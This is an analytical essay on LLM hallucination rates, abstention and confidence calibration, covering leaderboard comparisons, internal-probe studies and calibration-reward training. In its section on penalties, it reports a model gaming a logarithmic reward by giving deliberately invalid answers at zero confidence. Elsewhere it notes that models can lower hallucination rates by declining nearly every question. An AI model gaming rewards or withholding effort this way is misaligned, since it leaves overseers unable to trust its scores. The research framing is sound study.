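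Among models whose sizes are public, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which outscored larger versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, also outscored models of its own size and larger. By September 2026, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, 1%, though a model can get a rate that low by declining nearly every question.

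This is evidence against the simplest form of the scale view, though larger models may still have better information about their own errors than their behavior reflects.

### A year of new models

The table follows models from three developers on the first version of the test. The last two columns are calculated from the other two. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate is also calculated, from its net score of 33, as is GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, from the 4-point gain made by its successor.

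| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong per 100 | Partial or declined per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 92% | 38 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 88% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 49% | 22 | 23 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51% | 15% | 7 | 42 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22 | 13 |
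| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24 | 9 |

For most of the year, OpenAI's models made fewer errors only because they could answer more questions correctly. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, wrong answers fell from 49 to 38 per 100, but Sol almost never declined to answer. GPT-6 Astra changed this pattern in September. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. Astra got half as many questions wrong as Sol and left about 15 more per 100 without a full answer.

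OpenAI's own hallucination rates also favor Astra over Sol, but they use a different measure, so they can't be compared with the figures above, and such rates mean very little without a named test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the launch announcement first gave rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol, and that OpenAI changed them to 2% and 9.4% within hours.

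Google's models changed even more. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro took a 14-point lead in accuracy in late 2025, but its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It answered many more questions correctly than its predecessor but was just as unlikely to decline the ones it couldn't answer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 40 per 100 questions to 22, while right answers barely changed. By March, Artificial Analysis listed accuracy as 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

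That is close to what the scale view predicts. Suppose the two models knew the same facts, and 3.1 Pro withheld its least confident answers. Per 100 questions, it would have withheld about 17 wrong answers and one right one. If confidence in right answers and in wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, that requires an AUROC of about 0.91, which is higher than the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in published results. But this estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the models knew the same facts. If 3.1 Pro had also learned two new answers per 100 questions, it could have withheld three right ones with the same net loss of one, and an AUROC of 0.85 would have been enough.

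Anthropic's recent models, by contrast, declined a smaller share of the questions they could not answer. Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 93.4% of the questions and that its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Part of that rise is the quirk described above, since with Fable 5's number of errors its rate would still have been 67%. The rest came from additional wrong answers. Fable 5.1 gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the two models' net scores were level. Earlier, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* had reported that Opus 5 outscored Opus 4.8 by 7 points but also answered more often when unsure, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50%.

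Small differences in these figures shouldn't carry much weight. In June, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave Fable 5 a hallucination rate of 55%, nearly 9 points below the September figure for the same model. Safety filters had also diverted some of its questions, 9% according to Artificial Analysis (2026), to an older model, Opus 4.8, so some of the decisions about when to answer were not Fable 5's. The changes from Sol to Astra and from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro are far too large for these effects to explain.

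### Astra and Argon

Google's next large model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate of any leading model on the first version of the test. Tom's Hardware France reports a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for Astra, and an accuracy of 51% for Argon and 63% for Astra. Per 100 questions, Argon gives 51 right answers and about 7 wrong ones, while Astra gives 63 right and about 19 wrong.

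Which of them did better depends on the price of an error.

| Points lost per wrong answer | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 51 |
| 1 | 44 | 44 |
| 3 | 6 | 29 |

Astra is the better choice for someone who can easily check every answer, but Argon is much safer for someone who will act on the answers without checking them. The official net score uses a penalty of 1, which is almost exactly where the two models tie.

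Astra gives 12 more right answers than Argon and between 11 and 12 more wrong ones, so its additional answers are right about half the time. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, such answers add nothing to the score on average, which may explain the tie. The results are what we would see if Argon and Astra were the same model, set to require different levels of confidence before answering.

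These results would also appear if Argon knew less than Astra but had a better sense of its limits. To choose between these explanations, a tester needs to know how well Astra would do if it were as cautious as Argon. Astra answers about 82 questions in 100 and Argon about 58. If Astra withheld answers at random until it gave 58, 45 of the remaining answers would be right and 13 wrong, much worse than Argon. If it could sort its answers perfectly, all 58 would be right. To match Argon exactly, it would have to withhold 19% of its right answers and 61% of its wrong ones. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, that requires an AUROC of about 0.79.

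That figure is in the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues found, though sorting only the answers Astra gave may be harder than sorting all its answers, because it had already dropped some of the obvious guesses. So a stricter rule is enough to explain Argon's low hallucination rate, and the published results don't show whether Google also gave it better self-knowledge.

Settling this question would require a curve for each model, showing the accuracy of the answers it gives at every rate of abstention from none to nearly all. A leaderboard shows only one point on each curve. If Argon's curve were above Astra's at the same rates of abstention, Argon's answers would be more reliable at equal caution, but part of the difference could still be due to knowledge. Comparing the models' accuracy when they have to answer every question would show how much. The SimpleQA experiment described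 earlier measured this accuracy for two OpenAI models by telling them to guess. Measuring the rest of the curve requires either a stated confidence with each answer or several runs with different penalties written into the prompt. Neither is expensive compared with the cost of running the test itself.

### The second version

In October, Artificial Analysis changed the questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It drops the easy questions and the 600 that had been public, adds new ones, and uses a different model for grading. Because the questions and the grader both changed, the fall in Argon's hallucination rate from 15% on the old version to 4% on the new one isn't evidence that Argon changed.

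Scores within the new version can be compared with each other. At the start of November, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's successor to Argon, with the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The net score means that Carbon has the best balance of right and wrong answers. Argon is the model least likely to hallucinate, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon that way.

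Carbon's accuracy follows from its other two scores:

$$A-0.11\,(1-A)=0.54\quad\Rightarrow\quad A\approx 0.59.$$

Carbon gets about 59 of every 100 questions right and fewer than 5 wrong. Fable 5.1 gets 68 right, the most of any model, and about 22 wrong. Carbon scores higher than Fable 5.1 if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

Argon's position is more surprising. It has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score. Third place is 46, so Argon's accuracy can't be much above 48%. Carbon therefore gives at least 9 or 10 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon, and only two or three more wrong ones. About four in five of these additional answers were right, far above the 50% needed for answering to raise the net score. Carbon may know more, but Google released the two models about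 two weeks apart, so Argon was probably declining many questions it would have got right. Its low hallucination rate may be due as much to excessive caution as to self-knowledge.

Artificial Analysis now also counts abstention in its overall model ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up 5%. Together, these give Carbon about 10.3 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, though Fable 5.1 knows more of the answers. Carbon leads the whole index by one point. Kalai and colleagues asked for a prominent ranking like this, where a developer can move up by training a model to decline questions it cannot answer.

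The formula isn't ideal because it inherits a quirk of the hallucination rate. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more of the questions it now declines, its accuracy would rise, but so would its hallucination rate, and the two effects would almost exactly cancel. The net score, which the index doesn't use directly, would reflect the improvement in full.

### Unanswerable questions and forced answers

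AA-Omniscience contains only questions that have answers. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions had no good answer because they rested on a false premise, left out essential information or asked about something nobody knows. Larger models were hardly better at declining these questions. Training for reasoning made models worse at it, reducing abstention by 24% on average. They got worse even in mathematics and science, the main subjects of that training.

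The two studies set different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models state more accurate confidence. Reasoning about a trivia question can turn up a rival answer, whereas a model reasoning about a mathematics problem with a number missing can fill in a plausible number and carry on to a tidy result. A model trained by reinforcement on problems that all have solutions was never rewarded for pointing out that a problem has none. A carefully written prompt got the models to decline more often, so part of the failure was in the rule they were following for when to answer. The models tested date from 2025 and earlier, and the size of the effect may be out of date because the results of Google's and OpenAI's models on AA-Omniscience have changed so much since.

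The official prompt for Humanity's Last Exam asks for an answer and a confidence score, so a model can express doubt without declining. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best accuracy on the exam rose by 30 percentage points in a year. A gain like that can lower calibration error even if the models' confidence stays the same, as with the constant-confidence models described earlier.

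Of the two equally accurate models on Scale Labs' leaderboard, the worse-calibrated one has a calibration error of 51 points. Its error would have been 53.5 if it had claimed complete certainty in every answer, so its stated confidence gave readers almost no warning that more than half its answers were wrong. Artificial Analysis runs HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question version of the exam from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, with the official prompt, which includes a request for confidence scores. Those scores would show whether the newest models give readers a better warning, but Artificial Analysis reports only accuracy.

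### Which predictions held

The scale view predicted that newer models would decline a larger share of the questions they would otherwise get wrong, without giving up right answers, but only some models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro did, and judging from the totals, Astra appears to have done so too. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 declined less often than the less capable models they replaced, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models of the summer, hardly declined at all. The most accurate model on the leaderboard has a hallucination rate of around 70%, so either self-knowledge does not come with capability or models do not act on it.

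A weaker version of the view has more support. When developers made their models more cautious, the answers the models stopped giving were mostly wrong. That could happen only if the models already had a fair signal of which answers were likely to be wrong. Based on Yona and colleagues' figures, an ordinary signal would be enough for most of what Google and OpenAI achieved.

The incentive view explains more of the record. If it is right, models should guess by default, as nearly all of them did in 2025, and developers should be able to change this without waiting for a more capable model. The drop in hallucination rate from 88% to about 50% between two Gemini models with the same accuracy is hard to explain otherwise. But the incentive view doesn't explain why the developers diverged. They all compete on the same leaderboards, yet in the same autumn one was selling a model that declined or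 only partly answered 42% of questions, while another was selling a model that did so on 9%. The choice may reflect what each company thinks its customers want. AA-Omniscience may also have influenced it, since Google's large changes came after Artificial Analysis began publishing hallucination rates, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

The measurement view was right about Astra and Argon, whose results are compatible with equal self-knowledge even though their hallucination rates differ by 36 points. It can't explain away the change from Sol to Astra, because 4 more right answers and 19 fewer wrong ones are an improvement under any scoring rule. But that change doesn't show whether self-knowledge improved. Sol got 38 questions in 100 wrong and declined almost none, and it may already have had good reason to doubt many of those wrong answers.

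## Do models hold doubts that they do not express?

If an internal signal distinguished the questions GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong from those it got right, more training could teach the model to use that signal without teaching it new facts. Without such a signal, training it to decline more often would only make it decline more or less at random. It would then need information from outside, such as from a search tool, or would have to learn to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Researchers have looked for such a signal in models' internal workings.

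### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from these numbers. To build one for correctness, researchers collect a model's answers to many questions, mark each one right or wrong, and record the hidden state $h$ at a chosen token, often the last one of the question or the answer. The usual probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

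$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

The researchers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make $\hat{p}$ high for right answers and low for wrong ones, then test the probe on new questions.

If the probe works, the activations contain information that correlates with correctness, but the model may not use that information when it writes. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies errors, such as a difficult subject. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see if the model's behavior changes.

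### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, ran this kind of test on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature was active on known names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and another on unknown names such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

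When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller chat model, it declined almost every question about unknown names, and even one about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature, it declined far less often, so the model uses this signal. They had found the features in the base model, which suggests that post-training connected refusals to a signal that was already there. But the signal had little effect on what the model said about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, the model leaned towards "yes", and changing the features moved its answer only slightly.

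Researchers traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. In a chat, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model declined to answer because his name did not suppress the default features. It answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan, whose name did suppress them. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random. These interventions had to be strong, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, so this circuit is only part of the explanation.

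The clearest case of an unexpressed doubt comes from *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models. Two simple statistics calculated from the models' activations separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 at every model size. Yet the models said "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers. Training should be able to use this nearly perfect signal. The same statistics were no help with names the models did recognize. As the models grew, the number of familiar athletes they answered reliably about rose from 0 to 19 out of 42, but the statistics did not track this change.

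### A familiar name and a missing fact

When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Karpathy's name activated some of the features for familiar names and known answers. Those features suppressed the "can't answer" features, even though the model didn't know a paper of his, and the model then produced a plausible title from his field. It declined to answer when the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, and it declined without any intervention when they asked about a less well-known researcher. The default refusal depended on whether the model recognized the name, rather than on whether it knew a paper by that person.

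A model could still have a separate signal that it lacks a particular fact. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older Gemma chat model whose strength before an answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. This signal is useful, but much weaker than the one for unfamiliar names in the Polish models.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, examined errors of this kind in two small open models. One of them, Llama 3 8B, completed 12,293 factual statements and got 8,787 wrong. For each error, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the name in the statement and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, the error counted as "associated", meaning that the model had relied on something it had learned about that name. For example, a model trained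 on many texts that mention Barack Obama and Chicago together might complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Chicago". Llama made 1,406 associated errors, 16% of all its errors.

A probe on the last token separated Llama's other errors from its right answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but managed only 0.69 for associated errors. Token probability fell from 0.86 to 0.49, which is no better than chance. Part of this contrast comes from the sorting, which picks out errors that depend on the name as heavily as right answers do, and probably favors confident ones. The errors are real all the same, and they are more common for well-known subjects:

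| Wikipedia views of the subject | Right | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 1% of all errors in the lowest group and 29% in the highest. People presumably ask more about well-known subjects, so they would encounter these errors more often than a test of obscure facts suggests.

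Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline questions. After training on 1,000 of the other errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type. But it declined only 28% of the questions that led to associated errors, and 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not separate associated errors from right answers. Training directly on associated errors raised the 28% only to 33%.

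### Could wider knowledge make this failure more common?

A model that has read more recognizes more names. Suppose it recognizes the name in a share $F$ of questions, and also knows the fact in a share $K$. Familiarity can then mislead it in a share $F-K$. Wider knowledge raises both $F$ and $K$, so this failure becomes more common only if $F$ rises by more than $K$. Even if the failure becomes rarer, it can make up a growing share of the remaining errors, because errors about unfamiliar names may decline faster.

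Nobody seems to have tested this directly by asking models of increasing size the same questions and recording when they recognized the name but lacked the fact. The closest evidence is mixed. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger commercial ones. Failures to identify the subject fell from 55% to 12%, but errors of detail fell much less, and about 40% of the more capable models' responses still contained one false fact. This is consistent with errors about familiar subjects becoming a larger share of all errors, but not with their becoming more numerous. The Polish models recognized names almost perfectly at every size, and the larger ones were unreliable about fewer of the athletes they recognized.

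*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) examined a related problem in programming. The smallest models went along with 84% of theoretically impossible requests, and the largest with 32%. For requests involving plausible names of things that nobody had ever published, the rate fell only from 88% to 61%.

Familiarity also differs from fame. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that when models are wrong, they tend to name better-known people and things, such as a more famous director for an obscure film. But in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), which had models choose between scientists, every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one GPT setting, the error rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. This suggests that the errors come from specific associations, such as a scientist's link to a prize or university, rather than a general preference for famous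 names.

### Hard questions or the model's own ignorance?

A probe might succeed just by recognizing hard questions. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. They used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and recorded the states at the end of the question, before any answer. The other model's states usually worked about as well as the model's own. One reason is that the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so signs that one would fail also helped predict the other's failures.

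On questions that only one of the two models got right, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. This resembles the small difference that Kadavath and colleagues found with P(IK), their estimate of whether a model would know an answer. It makes sense that facts differ from mathematics, since two models can easily have memorized different facts. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for larger models. Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict the correctness of Llama 3 70B's answers better than Llama did.

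Comparing two answers to the same question rules out the question's difficulty as the reason one is right and the other wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) made this comparison early in the models' reasoning. Across different questions, hidden states added little to predictions of correctness that already accounted for difficulty, but they still helped distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question. The activations therefore contain some information about the attempt, not just the question.

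A probe may detect the model's opinion of its answer rather than whether the answer is right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, had four models of up to 14 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and name film actors, then asked each whether it believed its answer. Because a model's opinion usually matches the truth, Lu concentrated on cases where the model confidently rejected a right answer or confidently endorsed a wrong one. A probe that detects truth should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

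Lu built simple probes from right and wrong answers in one subject and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the right ones, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87 for that order. Lu then separated the activations associated with the model's opinion from those associated with correctness. The opinion part carried over to the new subject, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness part scored 0.17 to 0.44, worse than chance in every test.

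A probe like this works on most questions because the model's opinion is usually right. But it does not uncover a hidden doubt, since the model would give the same opinion if asked. The result covers only simple probes and deliberately unusual cases, but it explains how a probe can seem to detect truth on one kind of question and fail on another, much as P(IK) carried over only weakly from trivia to other tasks.

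### Measuring the same answers in different ways

A model's behavior can also reveal doubt, without anyone reading its activations. If a model answers the same question ten times, gives four different answers and states 95% confidence each time, the disagreement among its answers reveals uncertainty that its stated confidence does not reflect. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, looked for such mismatches in 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from 12 open models. They applied four measures to the same answers: stated confidence, P(True), a score that multiplies token confidences together, and agreement among ten attempts.

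Only agreement was well calibrated. Most models gave the same few high numbers as their stated confidence whether they were right or wrong, and many gave a P(True) close to 1 almost every time. The score from multiplying token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. At 99% confidence per token, a 500-token answer would score below 1%.

Müller and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to lettered answer options. Post-training had caused many models to put nearly all the probability on one letter. Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral showed this pattern, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mostly did not. The pattern was more closely associated with a model's developer than with its size, so training methods are the most likely cause.

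Agreement has an advantage because it uses ten attempts, while the other measures use one. When summarizing their results, Müller and colleagues also gave every non-empty confidence bin the same weight, so a bin with a handful of answers counted as much as one with thousands. Their conclusion is broadly consistent with Ghosh and colleagues' Brier scores.

### Errors that a model repeats

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further attempts all gave that same answer. In Qwen and Llama models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between attempts became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Checking for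 agreement therefore misses a larger share of a bigger model's errors.

The table gives the AUROC of several signals on TriviaQA, separately for errors that varied and errors that the model repeated.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B, varied | Llama 3.1 8B, repeated | Qwen2.5-14B, varied | Qwen2.5-14B, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
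| Agreement | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Probe trained on science questions | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on trivia | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Trivia probe plus a second model's states | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Almost by definition, agreement fails to distinguish right answers from repeated errors. Every repeated error has full agreement, so a right answer can at best tie with it. If 90% of the right answers are also unanimous, the AUROC is 0.45.

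The probes did better, so the activations contain some sign of error even when the model never changes its answer. They lost some accuracy when Tan and colleagues trained them on science and tested them on trivia, but far less than Lu's probes lost between mathematics and films. Other probes miss most errors of certain kinds. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe scored 72% of the wrong solutions in a category called "capability gap" as more likely right than wrong, and 80% in a model twice the size. These figures depend on the researchers' cut-off, so they don't show that the larger model's activations hold less information.

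A second model helps detect errors because different models rarely make the same ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But the help may come from what the second model knows rather than from any doubt in the first. When Tan and colleagues tried to detect a smaller Qwen model's self-consistent errors on science questions, its own hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.825, and those of the much larger Llama gave 0.874. Combining the two gave only 0.879.

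## Can calibration be trained without losing accuracy?

If a model's activations or repeated answers contain signs of error that its stated confidence leaves out, training might bring them into line. The most direct way is to change the reward. The ordinary correct-or-not reward described earlier takes no account of the confidence a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier score from that reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, discusses what could be wrong with its answer and then states a confidence $q$. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

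$$R=y-(q-y)^2.$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10%, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses 0.01.

The danger is that a model could make calibration easy by giving up on accuracy. If it answers every question with nonsense and states 0% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated. But if an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

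$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(p-q)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right. That reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With accurately stated confidence, the expected reward is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right, 0.16 for one with a 40% chance, and zero for one with no chance.

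### Penalties that make giving up pay

This argument doesn't work for every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier score, an honest answer earns

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

on average. For a coin-flip answer this is about −0.19, while a surely wrong answer at zero confidence scores 0. An honest answer breaks even only at a chance of about 65%, so below that the model does better by being wrong on purpose.

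The two rules differ in how heavily they penalize a right answer given with low confidence. At confidence $q$, the Brier penalty is larger for a right answer than for a wrong one by $1-2q$, which is never more than the one point awarded for being right. Under the logarithmic rule, the difference is $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which has no upper limit. Doubling the Brier penalty also breaks the guarantee, because an honest answer then has an expected score of $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%.

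Damani and colleagues tried the logarithmic version on a guessing game with five options, in which the model could also give an invalid answer. The model learned to give the invalid answer with 0% confidence almost every time, so it had zero accuracy and a perfect ECE. With the Brier version, it reached 34% accuracy. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the logarithmic version did not cause this failure and was only 2.6 points less accurate than the Brier version.

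Accuracy can collapse on ordinary questions too. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on hard mathematics, and both the logarithmic and the doubled Brier penalty drove its accuracy almost to zero. On HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed, the doubled Brier penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. We would expect these drops if the model were giving up on questions it was unlikely to answer correctly.

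With the normal Brier penalty, accuracy stayed within about a point of correctness-only training on most tests and fell by up to two points on the hard mathematics. But another reward that meets the same mathematical conditions lowered accuracy on the hard mathematics by 13 to 20 points, so meeting those conditions doesn't guarantee that training will produce the best behavior.

### What RLCR achieved

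Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. For some of the HotpotQA questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The table compares correctness-only training with RLCR on tasks like those used in training and on unfamiliar ones.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
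|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0 → 62.1 | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other tests | 53.9 → 56.2 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9 → 72.7 | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other tests | 52.5 → 50.9 | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

Correctness-only training raised the base model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its AUROC, which measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.54 to 0.50. RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on familiar tasks.

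The improvement in discrimination is smaller than the ECE of 0.03 suggests. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, while a model that stated 62% confidence every time would have scored about 0.235. When Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Qwen3-8B, accuracy again fell by about a point, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than a model with constant confidence would have scored.

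Most of the benefit came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to discuss its doubts lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when it skipped the discussion.

### The dispute over accuracy

Other groups who reran RLCR found larger losses in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, whose distillation work was discussed earlier, say it imposes a "capability tax". *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy and calibration conflict during training. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports losses that range from negligible to serious. But *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) arrived at the same reward in a different way and found that accuracy rose.

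| Study | Model and task | Accuracy (%), correctness-only → Brier reward | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 62.7 → 61.8 | 0.36 → 0.23 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6 → 66.0 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9 → 54.8 | 0.40 → 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5 → 52.1 | 0.35 → 0.29 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 57.4 → 56.5 | 0.37 → 0.14 |
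| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, science | 74.5 → 65.8 | 0.17 → 0.14 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Olmo-3-7B, tools | 68.4 → 60.6 | 0.29 → 0.21 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, very hard mathematics | 36.1 → 39.5 | 0.56 → 0.18 |

(Wu and colleagues used a smoothed version of ECE.)

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Ma and colleagues' correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer, 3.9 points above RLCR. When it also had to state a confidence, it scored 57.4%, only 0.9 points above RLCR. Most of the apparent accuracy loss from the calibration reward therefore came from having the model state a confidence at all. Zhang and colleagues also compared RLCR with a distillation method that scored 80.6% on science, but that method gives the model extra help during training. The fair comparison is with the 74.5% in the table, and RLCR still scores almost 9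 points lower.

The difficulty of the problems may explain more of it. Under RLCR, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one stated with the same confidence $q$, whereas under the ordinary reward the difference is always 1. Once a model has learned to state 10% confidence on a hard problem, solving it earns only 0.2 points more than failing. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a study of models that use tools, notes that at zero confidence a right answer earns no more than a wrong one. It proposes a reward under which every right answer earns at least one point more than any wrong one.

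Ma and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Compared with the baseline that also stated its confidence, RLCR was 2 points more accurate on MATH-500, a fairly easy set, and 7 points less accurate on the 2024 AIME, a hard competition. (The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 7 points is about two problems.) But difficulty can't fully explain when accuracy falls, because Wu and colleagues' model improved on harder problems than these, and Zhang and colleagues found their largest loss on science questions that the baseline mostly got right.

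Ma and colleagues offer a proof that calibration and accuracy conflict in training. A model tends to be more confident in its right answers, so if an overconfident model can lower its average confidence only by giving fewer confident answers, it will also give fewer right ones. The proof assumes that each response has a fixed confidence, as it does when confidence is measured by token probabilities. But a model that states its confidence as a number can change that number without changing its answer. This proof and Damani and colleagues' can both be correct, because this one is about the direction of individual training steps, while theirs is about the best behavior that training could reach.

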